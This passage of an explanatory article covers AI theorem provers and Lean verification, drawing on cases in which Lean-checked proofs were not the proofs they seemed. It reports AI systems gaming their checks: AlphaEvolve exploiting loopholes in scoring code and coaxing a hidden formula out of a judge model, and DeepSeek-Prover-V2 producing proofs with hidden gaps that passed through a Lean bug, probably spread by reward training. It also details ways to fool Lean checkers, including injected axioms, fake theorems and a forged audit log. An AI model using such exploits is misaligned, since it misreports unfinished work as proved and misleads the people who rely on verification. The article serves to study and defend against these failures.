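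Terence Tao said that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis. Bloom was less sure, and called it pure speculation that Erdős had miswritten the harder question. The 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its four authors had overlooked it. Boris Alexeev, the mathematician who ran Aristotle on the problem, believed the Lean theorem was faithful to the conjecture on Bloom's website, or slightly stronger. These accounts are compatible because the theorem can match the website, and the website can match the 1997 text, even if that text was not what Erdős meant.

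Aristotle solved a question that Erdős had published, so calling the proof an exploit seems too harsh. But describing the problem as "open for 30 years" made it sound harder than it was. Bloom put it at the level of a mathematical competition and doubted that anyone had thought about it seriously. Joseph Myers added in the same thread that problems don't divide cleanly into "solved" and "unsolved", since the literal statement of a problem can be much easier than the intended one.

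Problem 480 is a clearer case. Harmonic's news page claimed that Aristotle had solved "multiple open Erdos problems". In a post correcting an earlier one, the mathematician John Baez matched the claim to three problems and reported that Aristotle had found a trivial proof of the third, 480, by exploiting a formalization error.

### A score better than the optimum

The same thing can happen when a system searches for a mathematical object instead of a proof. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao et al., 2025) describes tests of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems, such as packing shapes into a box. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs that construct objects or search for them. A scoring program, usually written by the user, rates the results, and a language model rewrites the better programs to produce the next generation. The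 scoring program is the only specification of the problem, and the paper reports a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system found loopholes in this code instead of real solutions.

In one test, the team wanted to see whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover a known result about large graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. Alexander Razborov had already proved the smallest share of all possible triangles that a graph can have for every given share of all possible edges. Each candidate was a set of 100 graph-like objects, each giving one point on a plot of triangles against edges. The scoring program joined neighboring points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath.

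AlphaEvolve soon reached an area smaller than the one under Razborov's curve, which no valid set of graphs can do. Its points were all genuine, but the straight lines between them ran below the curve, where no graphs exist. For example, a graph with half of the possible edges can be triangle-free, and one with two-thirds must have at least 2/9 of the possible triangles. Halfway between, at 7/12 of the edges, the straight line gives 0.111, but Razborov's minimum is 0.119 because the curve bulges upward between the two points. The search had placed its points where the lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible.

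The corrected scoring program counted only the bounds that follow from each point. Removing edges never creates a triangle, so a point also bounds the minimum for every smaller share of edges. Adding edges raises the share of triangles by at most three times the increase in the share of edges. The program therefore drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to its right, and measured the area below all of these lines. This area is never smaller than the area under the true curve, wherever the search places its points. With the new scoring, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

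For other problems the team used stricter arithmetic. To count how often points lie on lines, a computer must tell whether a point is exactly on a line or only very close to it, which it can't do with rounded numbers. The team therefore allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This excludes valid arrangements that can't be drawn with such points and lines.

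Strict scoring does not always lower a result by much. In a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, the aim is to find the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns. A program that checks the object's position only at certain moments might miss a collision in between. The team therefore counted only the parts of the object that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This gave a volume of at least 1.81, slightly below their estimate of 1.84 but above the 1.77 they estimated for the best earlier candidate.

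Scoring was harder to fix when it depended on another language model. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve's programs could question a cheap model that knew a hidden function and was told not to reveal it. The best programs worded their questions so that the model revealed the formula. Restricting the replies to "yes" or "no" stopped this, but the model often answered wrongly, so the game was still a noisy test.

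*FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, requires a model to prove either a conjecture or its negation in Lean, rather than construct an object for a program to check. Epoch AI argues that such checks produce both false positives and false negatives, and that most open problems don't ask for a constructed object anyway. Requiring a proof removes the loopholes in the scoring code, but the result then depends entirely on the formal statement being correct, and the one for problem 480 was not.

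### When nobody knows the answer

The team found the error in the triangle score because Razborov had already solved the problem. On an open problem, a score beyond every known result would have looked like a discovery. Benchmark problems also have known solutions, so a reviewer can compare the Lean statement with one and judge whether a proof is suspiciously simple. An open problem has no known solution to check against, and an unexpectedly easy proof is often the first sign that something is wrong.

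Commenters in the thread about problem 124 disagreed about how far to trust this sign. Buzzard thought very short solutions unlikely for most interesting problems, and cited a theorem of logic which guarantees that some provable statements have only extremely long proofs. James Hanson objected that the theorem doesn't cover statements mathematicians care about, and that nobody can rule out a three-page elementary proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, though he still guessed that someone had written problem 124 down wrong. Timothy Chow added that many papers settle difficult problems with a short, ingenious argument. A short proof is therefore a good reason to reread the statement, but little more. Assuming that a long proof means the statement is right is a worse error, because a statement that is slightly too weak but still hard will have a long, impressive proof without raising suspicion.

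Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and other systems already help find bad statements in Formal Conjectures by regularly trying to prove and disprove its entries, much as Rute suggested for ProverBench. *Formal Conjectures* reports that inspecting the results mainly turns up misformalizations. The collection also includes 2,144 test statements, mostly simple facts with proofs, because a disproof of an easy special case suggests that a definition is wrong. Sometimes the fault is in the source, as with Erdős problem 978. Repeated attempts to formalize it showed that the English question needed several more hypotheses, which Bloom's website now includes.

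But a prover's failure is little evidence that a statement is wrong, since provers fail on most open problems whether or not they are stated correctly. An audit of 100 entries from the collection found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended. Only those three risk a false success. However, the sample contained no open problems, and half of it consisted of tests, textbook facts and supporting lemmas. Errors may well be more common among the 1,642 open conjectures, because there are no known proofs to expose them.

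Simple problems are easier to formalize correctly. *OEIS Open* (2026) argues that conjectures about integer sequences carry a relatively low risk of misformalization because they mostly involve integers and elementary operations, not long chains of library definitions. Problem 124 is also stated in simple terms, but that doesn't help when the source omits a condition.

### Securing the statement as well as the proof

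One precaution is for a person to write the theorem statement and leave only the proof to the machine. For Erdős problem 367, Tao got a proof of a key identity from Google's Gemini Deep Think and rewrote it in more elementary form. Alexeev then used Aristotle to formalize the proof in Lean. Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* quotes Tao as saying that Alexeev formalized the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits".

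Several famous 2026 results had stronger protection because other people had written the Lean statement before the proof existed. Formal Conjectures already had statements of the Jacobian conjecture, about polynomial maps, and of the Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. After mathematicians announced a counterexample to the first and a solution to the second, the formal proofs used these statements. OpenAI also used a statement from Formal Conjectures for its proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with an outside force, can break down in finite time. Its Lean theorem changes only technical details of that statement, such as imports and notation, and establishes two of the four alternatives in the official Millennium Prize problem.

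A statement fixed in advance can't be altered to suit the proof, but it can still be wrong. The Lean statement of problem 124, for example, was in the Formal Conjectures collection before Aristotle solved it. The collection's maintainers therefore check the statement again by hand whenever a proof of an open conjecture arrives.

This second look matters more now that Lean proofs often appear before a readable explanation. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes Lean as a time-stamp that lets people claim a theorem before writing it up in full. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems, held back one result because its Lean verification was unfinished. One commenter on the post thought a wrongly coded statement was more likely than a bug in Lean. Another warned that people who don't know Lean and let AI write their code don't know what they have formalized.

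Experts already give some weight to formal verification before they study the proof themselves. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that OpenAI's proof of a problem he had partly solved in 2016 was correct, and mentioned a reported Lean formalization. Giving weight to a formalization is reasonable when judging whether the steps of a proof are correct, but not when judging whether the theorem it proves is the one intended.

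According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, Palomar, a registry of completed Lean projects, uses two separate checks. A mechanical check establishes that the proof proves the registered statement. The other, done with help from a language model, compares that statement with its English description. This second check is fallible, and neither check tests whether the result is new or important.

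People can also translate the proof back into ordinary mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle solved Erdős problem 728, the first Erdős problem that mathematicians regarded as fully resolved by AI on its own. The final output was a Lean proof, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) rewrites it so that more mathematicians can follow it. The November 2026 proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, in quantum computing theory, had a Lean certificate, and specialists had also worked through the argument themselves.

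## DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the Lean bug that hid unfinished proofs

In the cases so far, the proofs that Lean accepted were valid, and the problem was what they proved. But in April 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 produced a few proofs that were missing their main argument. DeepSeek counted the theorems as proved because the version of Lean it used, 4.9.0, reported no errors or warnings. A bug had kept the theorems from reaching Lean's proof kernel, so the kernel never approved them.

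### How an unfinished proof passed in silence

When a proof contains the placeholder `sorry`, Lean fills the gap with an axiom, `sorryAx`, which can prove any proposition. It also prints the warning "declaration uses 'sorry'", and a well-designed harness then rejects the proof.

The tactic `apply?` can leave a gap too. It searches the library for theorems that fit the current goal and prints them as suggestions. If none of them finishes the goal, `apply?` closes it with a hidden `sorry`. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, Eric Wieser explained that this spares users an "unsolved goals" error on a goal they are still working on. The gap is normally harmless because Lean still prints the warning. Another participant, Pietro Monticone, confirmed that Lean 4.9.0 did so when `apply?` was the entire proof of a false statement.

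The warning disappeared only when the proof also contained a mistake about universes. Lean sorts types into numbered levels, called universes, to avoid paradoxes like the set of all sets. Cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, exist separately at every level. A proof that turns the number 5 into a cardinal must do so at a particular level, and if nothing determines the level, Lean introduces a variable for it. A theorem about ordinary numbers has no such variable in its statement, so leaving one in the proof is an error.

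Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace how the gap and the universe error combined:

1. `apply?` fails to prove a goal and fills it with a hidden gap, without reporting an error.
2. Lean finishes translating the script, finds the stray universe variable and stops.
3. The universe error doesn't appear either. Lean usually inserts a hidden gap only after reporting an error, so it treats later errors that involve the gap as side effects and suppresses them.
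4. Because Lean has stopped, it never adds the theorem to its environment, the record of everything declared so far. The proof kernel would have checked the proof at this point, and Lean would have printed the warning about `sorry`.

Either fault alone would have produced a message, but together they produced none, and DeepSeek's harness treated the absence of a message as a pass. According to Rute, DeepSeek had relied on Lean's REPL (read-eval-print loop), a program that passes code to Lean and returns Lean's messages.

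### Putnam 2005 A4

One of the affected proofs is for problem A4 of the 2005 Putnam Competition, an annual mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. The task is to prove that if an n × n matrix of 1s and −1s has mutually orthogonal rows and contains an a × b block made up entirely of 1s, then ab ≤ n. Rows are mutually orthogonal when the entry-by-entry products of any two different rows sum to zero.

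A short proof uses the sum of the a rows that run through the block. Each row has squared length n and the rows are orthogonal, so the sum has squared length an. The sum also has the entry a in each of the block's b columns, so its squared length is at least a²b. Therefore a²b ≤ an, and dividing by a gives ab ≤ n.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B wrote this chain instead:

ab = toNat(ab) ≤ toNat(n) = n

Here `toNat` is short for `Cardinal.toNat`, which converts a cardinal to a natural number. The two equalities convert a number into a cardinal and back, which changes nothing. The inequality in the middle is the original problem in different notation, and the model's entire argument for it is `apply?`. The proof never uses the assumption that the rows are orthogonal, and the claim is false without it. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix of 1s has a block with ab = 4.

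The detour through cardinals is mathematically unnecessary, but it introduces the stray universe variable. Monticone noted that the proof would not compile if an ordinary `sorry` replaced `apply?`. This fits the explanation above, since an explicit `sorry` does not suppress other errors.

### The "skill" in DeepSeek's paper

The A4 proof was public because DeepSeek had printed it as an example of good work. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", Ren and colleagues reported that the 7B model had solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the 671B model had not, which raised DeepSeek's combined total from 49 to 62 of the benchmark's 658 formalized Putnam problems. The 7B model often used `Cardinal.toNat` and a related lemma, `Cardinal.natCast_inj`, neither of which appeared in the larger model's output. Ren and colleagues concluded that the technique seemed to help with problems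 that require "nuanced manipulation of cardinal values". Both of the proofs they printed as examples rely on `apply?`. One is for A4, and the other is for problem B4 from 2007, which asks how many pairs of polynomials satisfy an equation.

The paper's results contained another warning sign. The 7B model had found the 13 extra solutions in a fast mode, in which it writes a proof without first reasoning in words. This was the weakest of DeepSeek's four combinations of model and mode on miniF2F, ProofNet, ProverBench and CombiBench. But on PutnamBench, with 1,024 attempts per problem, it solved 23 problems, while the same model solved 11 when it reasoned first and the 671B model solved 16 in fast mode. A weak system that does unusually well on one hard benchmark may have a real specialty, but someone should read its proofs before accepting the result.

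Lean users did so within a day of the release. Wang Jingting, who had been running the 7B model locally, pointed out in the thread that both printed proofs used `apply?` and proved nothing else of substance. Jason Rute noticed that the A4 proof ignored most of its assumptions, and asked whether the problem was misstated or DeepSeek's harness was faulty. Marco Dos Santos then ran the A4 proof through the Kimina Lean Server, a proof checker from the makers of Kimina-Prover, which classified it as using `sorry`. Monticone tested both proofs in Lean 4.9.0 and found them incomplete.

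The PutnamBench proofs were not yet public, but the miniF2F proofs were. Auguste Poiroux rechecked all the miniF2F proofs with his own tool in Lean 4.9.0 and at first found no problems, because his tool repeated DeepSeek's mistake of relying on Lean's messages. Monticone had spotted an incomplete proof in the validation half, and a plain text search for `apply?` later confirmed that no other file contained the tactic.

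The goal of that proof is to show that n nonnegative numbers whose product is 1 have a sum of at least n. The usual argument applies the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which says that the average of m nonnegative numbers is at least the mth root of their product. The model stated this inequality as a step and closed it with `apply?`. As in mathd_algebra_275, the exponent 1/m rounds down to 0 when m is 2 or more, so the step claims that the average of any two or more nonnegative numbers is at least 1. That is false, so the step could not have been proved.

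The bug affected at least three proofs. Removing the miniF2F proof lowers DeepSeek's validation score by 0.4 percentage points and leaves the headline test score of 88.9% unchanged. On PutnamBench, the two printed examples account for two of the 13 extra solutions. The other 11 were suspect because the 7B model often used the cardinal trick, but the discussion in May 2025 did not establish how many were genuine. InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at Epoch AI, as saying that discussion on the chat server suggested "the PutnamBench proofs are nonsense". That claim went beyond the available evidence, which concerned only the 7B model. The 49 solutions in the headline result came from the 671B model, whose output did not contain the cardinal pattern. DeepSeek sent its PutnamBench proofs for verification to George Tsoukalas, who runs the benchmark's leaderboard.

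### The axiom audit

An axiom audit lists every unproved assumption a theorem depends on. In Lean, the command `#print axioms` followed by a theorem's name does this by tracing the theorem's proof, and every earlier result it uses, back to the axioms. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three: `propext`, which makes equivalent propositions equal; `Quot.sound`, which Lean uses to treat related objects as the same; and `Classical.choice`, a form of the axiom of choice. If `sorryAx` appears in the list, there is a gap in the proof itself or in an earlier result it uses.

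Rute worked out which checks would have caught the `apply?` bug. `#print axioms` would have caught it, because Lean had never stored the theorem and the command returns an error when a theorem does not exist. Compiling the files with Lean's standard build command would have missed the bug, because Lean reported no error. lean4checker alone would also have missed it, because it only rechecks stored theorems with the proof kernel. The error from `#print axioms` does not mention `sorryAx`, so a harness that merely searched the output for that name would still have passed the A4 proof. An audit must therefore require the command to return a list that contains nothing beyond the three permitted axioms.

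While investigating the miniF2F proof, Thomas Zhu came across a separate bug that affected the audit in a newer version of Lean. Participants found that in a release candidate of Lean 4.19.0, `#print axioms` reported no axioms for an openly unfinished proof of False with an unused universe variable. Version 4.18.0 correctly listed `sorryAx`. Even the faulty version printed an error about the universe variable, and any later theorem that cited the proof failed because the proof kernel could not find it. The bug did not affect DeepSeek's results, since DeepSeek used a much older version.

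For a few hours, however, it looked as though the model had found a way around the audit too. Rute first described the problem as a soundness bug. Patrick Massot objected that a soundness bug is specifically a fault that lets the proof kernel accept something false. He said the main mistake was in an AI pipeline that never checked whether the kernel had accepted the theorem. Rute withdrew the term. The distinction matters for the repair because a soundness bug would cast doubt on other Lean proofs, while this bug affected only people who relied on Lean's messages.

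Lean 4.20.0 fixed the `apply?` bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that harnesses use a patched version and check the output of `#print axioms`. They also point to comparator, a stricter evaluator that the Lean community has since released.

### Did reinforcement learning teach the trick?

Rute wrote that the model had learned to combine `apply?` with a jump between universes. A participant posting as GasStationManager called this standard behavior for any model trained by reinforcement learning.

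This is plausible, because DeepSeek's training rewarded every proof that passed the check. If that check had the same flaw as the one used for testing, a proof with a hidden gap earned the same reward as a complete one. Patterns in the 7B model's proofs also suggest this. A model might well try `apply?` on a hard goal, because people use it constantly, but converting ordinary numbers to cardinals and back has no obvious purpose in A4 except to trigger the bug.

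The co-occurrence of `apply?` and a universe error in the published proofs is weaker evidence than it looks. Lean printed a warning whenever `apply?` left a gap without a universe error, so a harness that checked for warnings would have rejected those attempts. Every surviving proof with a hidden gap would therefore contain both, even if the model combined them by chance. The comparison between the two models is better evidence, because DeepSeek tested both in the same way and the cardinal lemmas were common only in the 7B model's output.

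The habit may also have begun before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek first trained its provers by expert iteration, in which a model attempts unsolved problems and its accepted proofs become training data for the next round. Wrongly accepted proofs would also be passed on this way. The published miniF2F proof may be an example, since Ren and colleagues collected their results on the validation half during this earlier stage. If the proof dates from then, at least one hidden gap entered the training data before reinforcement learning began.

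However, both models trained on proofs from expert iteration, and only the smaller one developed the habit of using the cardinal trick. Something in the 7B model's later training probably strengthened it. Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate, but the 7B model also started from a different base model and learned from proofs that the 671B model had generated. To separate these explanations, DeepSeek would have to count how often the combination appears in all attempts, including rejected ones, before and after each stage of training, and Ren and colleagues don't report those counts. Selection for passing proofs probably spread the trick, but the evidence doesn't show which stage of training did most of the selecting.

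### Vamshi and Yang's audit

In August 2026, Vamshi and Yang published the first systematic count of such proofs in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*. They ran `#print axioms` on every proof that compiled in their experiments, which tested a new search method on three provers: DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7B version of Kimina-Prover. The baseline was whole-proof sampling, in which a prover writes a fixed number of complete proofs independently.

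Their own method is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more effort on branches that have done well so far. Each branch is a proof plan in English. In every round, the system picks a promising plan, has the model suggest four next steps, and writes several complete proofs for each. It scores each step by combining the model's own rating of the step with the share of the step's proofs that pass the Kimina Lean Server, and this score helps it choose the next plan. Over four rounds with four steps each, the system makes 32 attempts if it writes two proofs per step, or 128 if it writes eight.

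The audit removed a proof only if its theorem depended on `sorryAx`. For DeepSeek's model on PutnamBench, the results were:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-proof sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 31% |
| Whole-proof sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 | 43% |

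More attempts produced more false passes under both methods. With whole-proof sampling, going from 32 to 128 attempts appeared to solve five more problems, but only one of those gains was real. With tree search, the same increase added nine real solutions and eight false ones.

There is much weaker evidence that a larger budget also raises the *share* of false passes. The share rose from 31% to 44% under whole-proof sampling but barely moved under tree search. The rise depends on very small numbers, since one more false pass among the 13 early solutions would have made the first figure 38%. Vamshi and Yang ran PutnamBench only once for each setting, whereas they averaged their other benchmarks over five runs, so nobody knows how much these counts vary by chance.

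The same caution applies to the comparison between methods. At 32 attempts, tree search had a larger share of false passes than whole-proof sampling, 41% against 31%, but at 128 attempts the shares were almost equal. The simplest reading is that tree search finds more passing proofs, both real and false. The audit still reduces its lead over whole-proof sampling, from 14 problems to seven at 32 attempts and from 26 to 15 at 128.

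Vamshi and Yang decline to attribute the counts to the search procedure. The search could plausibly have affected them, because a false pass raised a branch's score and so drew more attempts to it. But their method also differs from the baseline in other ways. For example, they tell the model to turn each planned step into an intermediate goal, which creates more places where `apply?` can hide a gap.

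The other two provers produced no such proofs on any of the four benchmarks, under either method. Replacing whole-proof sampling with tree search raised Goedel-Prover-V2's solutions from 18 to 26 at 32 attempts and from 22 to 36 at 128 attempts, and all of them passed the audit. Both of these provers had also been trained by reinforcement learning on Lean's verdicts, so this kind of training doesn't always lead a model to produce such proofs, and adding tree search didn't lead these two to produce them either. DeepSeek's model had no false passes on miniF2F or on two physics benchmarks. Vamshi and Yang suggest that it didn't know the physics well enough to build a working exploit around it, but they did not test this.

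They describe all of this as the Lean 4.9.0 bug persisting in version 4.15.0, which they used, but their printed example looks different. It is a proof for problem B5 from the 1997 Putnam Competition, which asks solvers to show that two towers of powers (2 to the 2 to the 2, and so on), one with n twos and the other with n − 1, leave the same remainder when divided by n. The model's proof uses no cardinals. It sets up an induction and tries several tactics on the main step, with `apply?` as a late fallback. `#print axioms` lists `sorryAx` along with the three standard axioms, which means that Lean had added the theorem to its environment, as it never did with the A4 theorem. The proof kernel had checked the B5 proof, but the proof relied on `sorryAx`, an axiom that can prove any statement. The harness, rather than Lean, seems to have missed the gap in this case, and a newer version of Lean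 might not have helped.

The audit reliably detects hidden gaps and needs only one extra line per proof, but it can't detect a misformalized statement. Vamshi and Yang applied it after the search had finished, so false passes had already guided the search. Running it on every attempt, before the score goes back into the tree, would prevent this, and comparing that version with the original would show how much the search had contributed to the false passes. In May 2025, GasStationManager had recommended the same precaution for training, arguing that strict checking from the start is somewhat slower but takes less effort than repairing a model that has learned from false passes.

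## Ways a Lean file can pass without a proof

The gaps in DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs went unnoticed because of a bug, which the Lean developers have since fixed. But Lean also has documented features that can make an unproved file look proved. Each has a legitimate use but adds to the trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for a verdict to be trustworthy.

### Features that can stand in for a proof

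The simplest way is to use the `axiom` command, which lets mathematicians assume a result that nobody has formalized and work out what follows. If a file contains an axiom that states the target theorem, a prover can cite that axiom instead of proving the theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this axiom injection. Anyone who accepts the result is then trusting the axiom, which an axiom audit lists by name.

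A `sorry` can also be in an imported file. Large projects often leave some lemmas unfinished so that people can work on other parts. Lean prints its warning at the unfinished lemma, not at the theorems that use it. The Lean Language Reference notes that the blue check marks beside a theorem in the editor appear even when one of its dependencies is incomplete. The unproved lemma becomes part of the trusted computing base, and an audit of the theorem's axioms shows `sorryAx`.

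Lean can settle some statements by calculation, such as whether a particular number is prime. With the ordinary tactic `decide`, the proof kernel works through the calculation, which can be very slow. The tactic `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it and adds the answer as an axiom, so the result depends on the compiler as well as the kernel.

A proof that uses `native_decide` also depends on any replaced implementations. A definition that is convenient for proofs may run slowly, so Lean lets programmers attach a faster version with attributes such as `implemented_by` and `extern`. Ordinary proofs ignore the faster version, but `native_decide` uses it to compute the answer, and Lean doesn't check that it agrees with the definition. In the thread *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025), Niels Voss counted hundreds of such replacements in Lean and thought it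 very unlikely that all were correct. Because users can add more, *ofReduceBool and all that* (Carneiro, 2025) objects that the tactic trusts "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler", and that its axiom is informative only when it is absent from an audit.

For years, the audit listed the same general axiom, `Lean.ofReduceBool`, for every native computation, and it could omit other axioms. Wieser (2025), in *Axioms used by csimp are not reported*, used a false axiom to justify a replacement rule for the compiler, and the audit of the resulting theorem listed `Lean.ofReduceBool` but not the false axiom. Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced a change that gives each native computation its own axiom, whose name can be traced to the tactic responsible. The new name identifies the computation but not the replaced code behind it. A harness that rejects only `Lean.ofReduceBool` would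 miss the new axioms, whereas one with a list of permitted axioms needs no update.

Metaprograms are harder to audit. Tactics are programs written in Lean, and users can write new ones that have access to the environment, Lean's record of declarations. Limperg (2023), in *PSA about trusting Lean proofs*, showed that a few lines of code can insert a "theorem" of False into this record without sending it to the proof kernel. Lean treats everything in the record as already checked by the kernel, so other theorems can cite the fake one, and the audit reported no axioms. Direct access lets Lean save and reload declarations without rechecking them, but it also makes every metaprogram that runs during compilation part of the trusted computing base, including those in imported libraries.

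A metaprogram can also fake the audit's output. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) describes a system that searches for flight-control designs and certifies them in Lean. Its harness read the axiom reports from the build log. During an adversarial review, language-model agents found that a submission could print a false report into that log, and the harness had accepted a proof of False. A separate program now inspects the dependencies directly.

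Finally, a file can change what the statement means. Lean lets users define what `+` does for a given type. Rute pointed out that if a file redefines `+` on natural numbers as multiplication, then 1 + 0 = 0 becomes a theorem, because 1 × 0 = 0. Lean still displays it as 1 + 0 = 0. The proof is valid and uses no suspicious axiom, so neither the audit nor a recheck by the proof kernel detects the change.

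### Five defences

The weakest defence is to search the submitted text for `sorry`. This takes almost no time, but it misses axioms, unfinished lemmas in other files and the gaps that `apply?` leaves. An axiom audit catches all of these. However, the audit doesn't compare the submission with the original problem or recheck the environment, so a fake theorem passes.

Fake theorems can be caught by sending every declaration in a file back through the proof kernel. Within a day of Limperg's post, another participant, Morrison, had a prototype that did this, and it rejected the false theorem. The official tool, lean4checker, also does this, reading the declarations from Lean's compiled binary (`.olean`) files. But it has no trusted statement to compare them with, so it can't detect that `+` has changed meaning or that the expected theorem is missing. It also doesn't reject custom axioms.

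SafeVerify, written by the Lean user GasStationManager, adds that comparison. It takes two `.olean` files, one compiled from the trusted statement and one from the submission. After replaying both, it checks that each target theorem appears in the submission with the same name and type, that completed definitions are unchanged, and that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. The tool's documentation on Reservoir, *SafeVerify*, warns that it doesn't detect replaced implementations or code that alters other files while the submission compiles.

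The strictest tool is comparator, from the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean. Its developer, Henrik Böving, described the design after Rute (2025), in *FRO's new verifier*, asked about it. The user supplies a trusted file, called the challenge, which states the theorem and has `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator then works through these steps:

1. It compiles the submission in a sandbox, which limits the files that the submission's code can change.
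2. A separate program exports the compiled submission as text. Comparator reads this text and never loads the submission's `.olean` file.
3. It compares the theorem with the challenge, along with every definition on which the statement depends. A redefined `+` fails here.
4. It rejects any axiom that isn't on the user's list.
5. It sends the exported proof, including the library results it uses, through the proof kernel.

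Böving said that the comparison logic is only 176 lines of code and that most of the running time goes into the precautions around it. A newer option, `--paranoid`, also runs several independent checkers. They are useful because some bugs in the proof kernel can still be exploited after the export, including two that The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists as fixed.

Comparator greatly reduces what a person has to read. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) describes a human-led project to formalize a theorem in Fourier analysis. The project's definitions and main statements are in a 170-line file, less than 1% of the total. If comparator accepts the proof, a reader who trusts Lean's library needs to study only that file.

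Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, add another safeguard against AI agents that can run commands on their own machine. The agent works in one isolated container and comparator runs in another. Only the proof's source text passes between them, so the agent gains nothing by altering its own copy of Lean or the library.

Comparator can't check whether the challenge expresses the intended problem. A solver can also easily exploit it when the challenge asks for a definition as well as a proof. For example, a challenge might ask the solver to define a proposition A and prove that a conjecture is equivalent to A. The intended definition of A is "true" or "false", but the solver can define A as the conjecture itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Reservoir's *Comparator* therefore tells users to have someone or something else check such definitions.

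The two strict checkers, SafeVerify and comparator, rarely disagree. When Adamczewski rechecked one model's *OEIS Open* results with comparator, it rejected solutions to five conjectures that SafeVerify had accepted. The Lean statements of all five conjectures had an unusual defect. Comparator also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected after running out of resources. These changes lowered the number of solved conjectures from 147 to 144.

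In practice, many people used weaker checks. In *Does anyone use Comparator?* (December 2025), Rute put that question to several people working on AI proofs. Boris Alexeev, who had run Aristotle on Erdős problems, checked proofs by hand or with a script he called "definitely easily exploitable". Thomas Zhu said that the team behind Seed-Prover, another AI prover, looked for errors, `sorry` warnings and extra axioms, and compared the final theorem with the original statement. The Seed-Prover checks would stop axiom injection and a redefined `+`, but not necessarily a fake theorem in the environment.

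### The malformed number

In early January 2026, Hanson posted a short file that "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem and passed both lean4checker and SafeVerify (*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, 2026). The file was much shorter than Andrew Wiles's real proof of the theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive integers when n is greater than 2.

Hanson's file used an operation that bypasses Lean's type rules to create a value labeled as a natural number but with memory contents that no natural number can have. A metaprogram then passed this value to the proof kernel inside a definition. Using its fast built-in arithmetic for natural numbers, the kernel confirmed both that the value was not less than or equal to a certain bound and that it was not greater than that bound. These results contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction,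 including Fermat's Last Theorem. The axiom audit listed only `propext`, one of Lean's three standard axioms.

lean4checker and SafeVerify were fooled because they load `.olean` files, which preserve the malformed value exactly. Comparator wasn't, because the export to text turned the value into an ordinary number and the contradiction disappeared.

GasStationManager released a fix for SafeVerify about five and a half hours after the post. The tool was supposed to reject definitions marked `unsafe`, but it checked for them after the replay, which had already left them out. It now checks before the replay. This stops Hanson's file, but Böving thought the problem affected much more than natural numbers. An `.olean` file contains memory addresses that Lean follows without validating, so a skilled attacker could probably corrupt other objects too. In Böving's view, the only consistent defence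 is not to load these files.

Participants disagreed about whether Hanson had found a soundness bug. Hanson wasn't sure, since the file deliberately gave the proof kernel a malformed object. It felt like a bug to GasStationManager, who argued that the proof kernel should either handle natural numbers robustly or leave fast arithmetic to the compiler. Böving replied that everyday Lean is a "fast path" that assumes its user "is kind and well intended". The proof kernel assumes its input was built by Lean's normal rules. Checking every object would be impractical, so a separate checker handles hostile input.

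The proof kernel checked and accepted Hanson's proof, whereas Limperg's fake theorem never reached it. In the DeepSeek discussion, Patrick Massot defined a soundness bug as a fault that lets the proof kernel accept something false. Hanson's example fits that definition unless malformed input doesn't count. The developers have since used the term quite broadly. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) calls a different flaw a soundness bug even though only a malicious metaprogram could exploit it, and adds that such programs already have "other, blunter, ways" to get bad proofs accepted.

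Böving is right that the design can't protect the proof kernel from a program that shares its memory. But people ran lean4checker and SafeVerify because they didn't trust a file, so the label makes no difference to them. Hanson noted that someone might have used the file to collect rewards from TheoremMarketplace, a website that offers bounties for proofs and used SafeVerify. The site's developer, Vadim Fomin, had limited it to play money because he wasn't confident the checking was robust.

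### The string slice

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published in September 2026, describes another false proof of the theorem. This one exploits a replaced implementation. The security firm found the flaw while testing a new code-review method with OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

The flaw was in a low-level function that extracts a slice of a string. For a one-byte slice at an extremely large position, far past the end of the string, the function's logical definition returns an empty string, but the compiled version returned the entire string. Ordinary evaluation could therefore prove that the slice was empty, while `native_decide` could prove that the same slice contained text, which is a contradiction.

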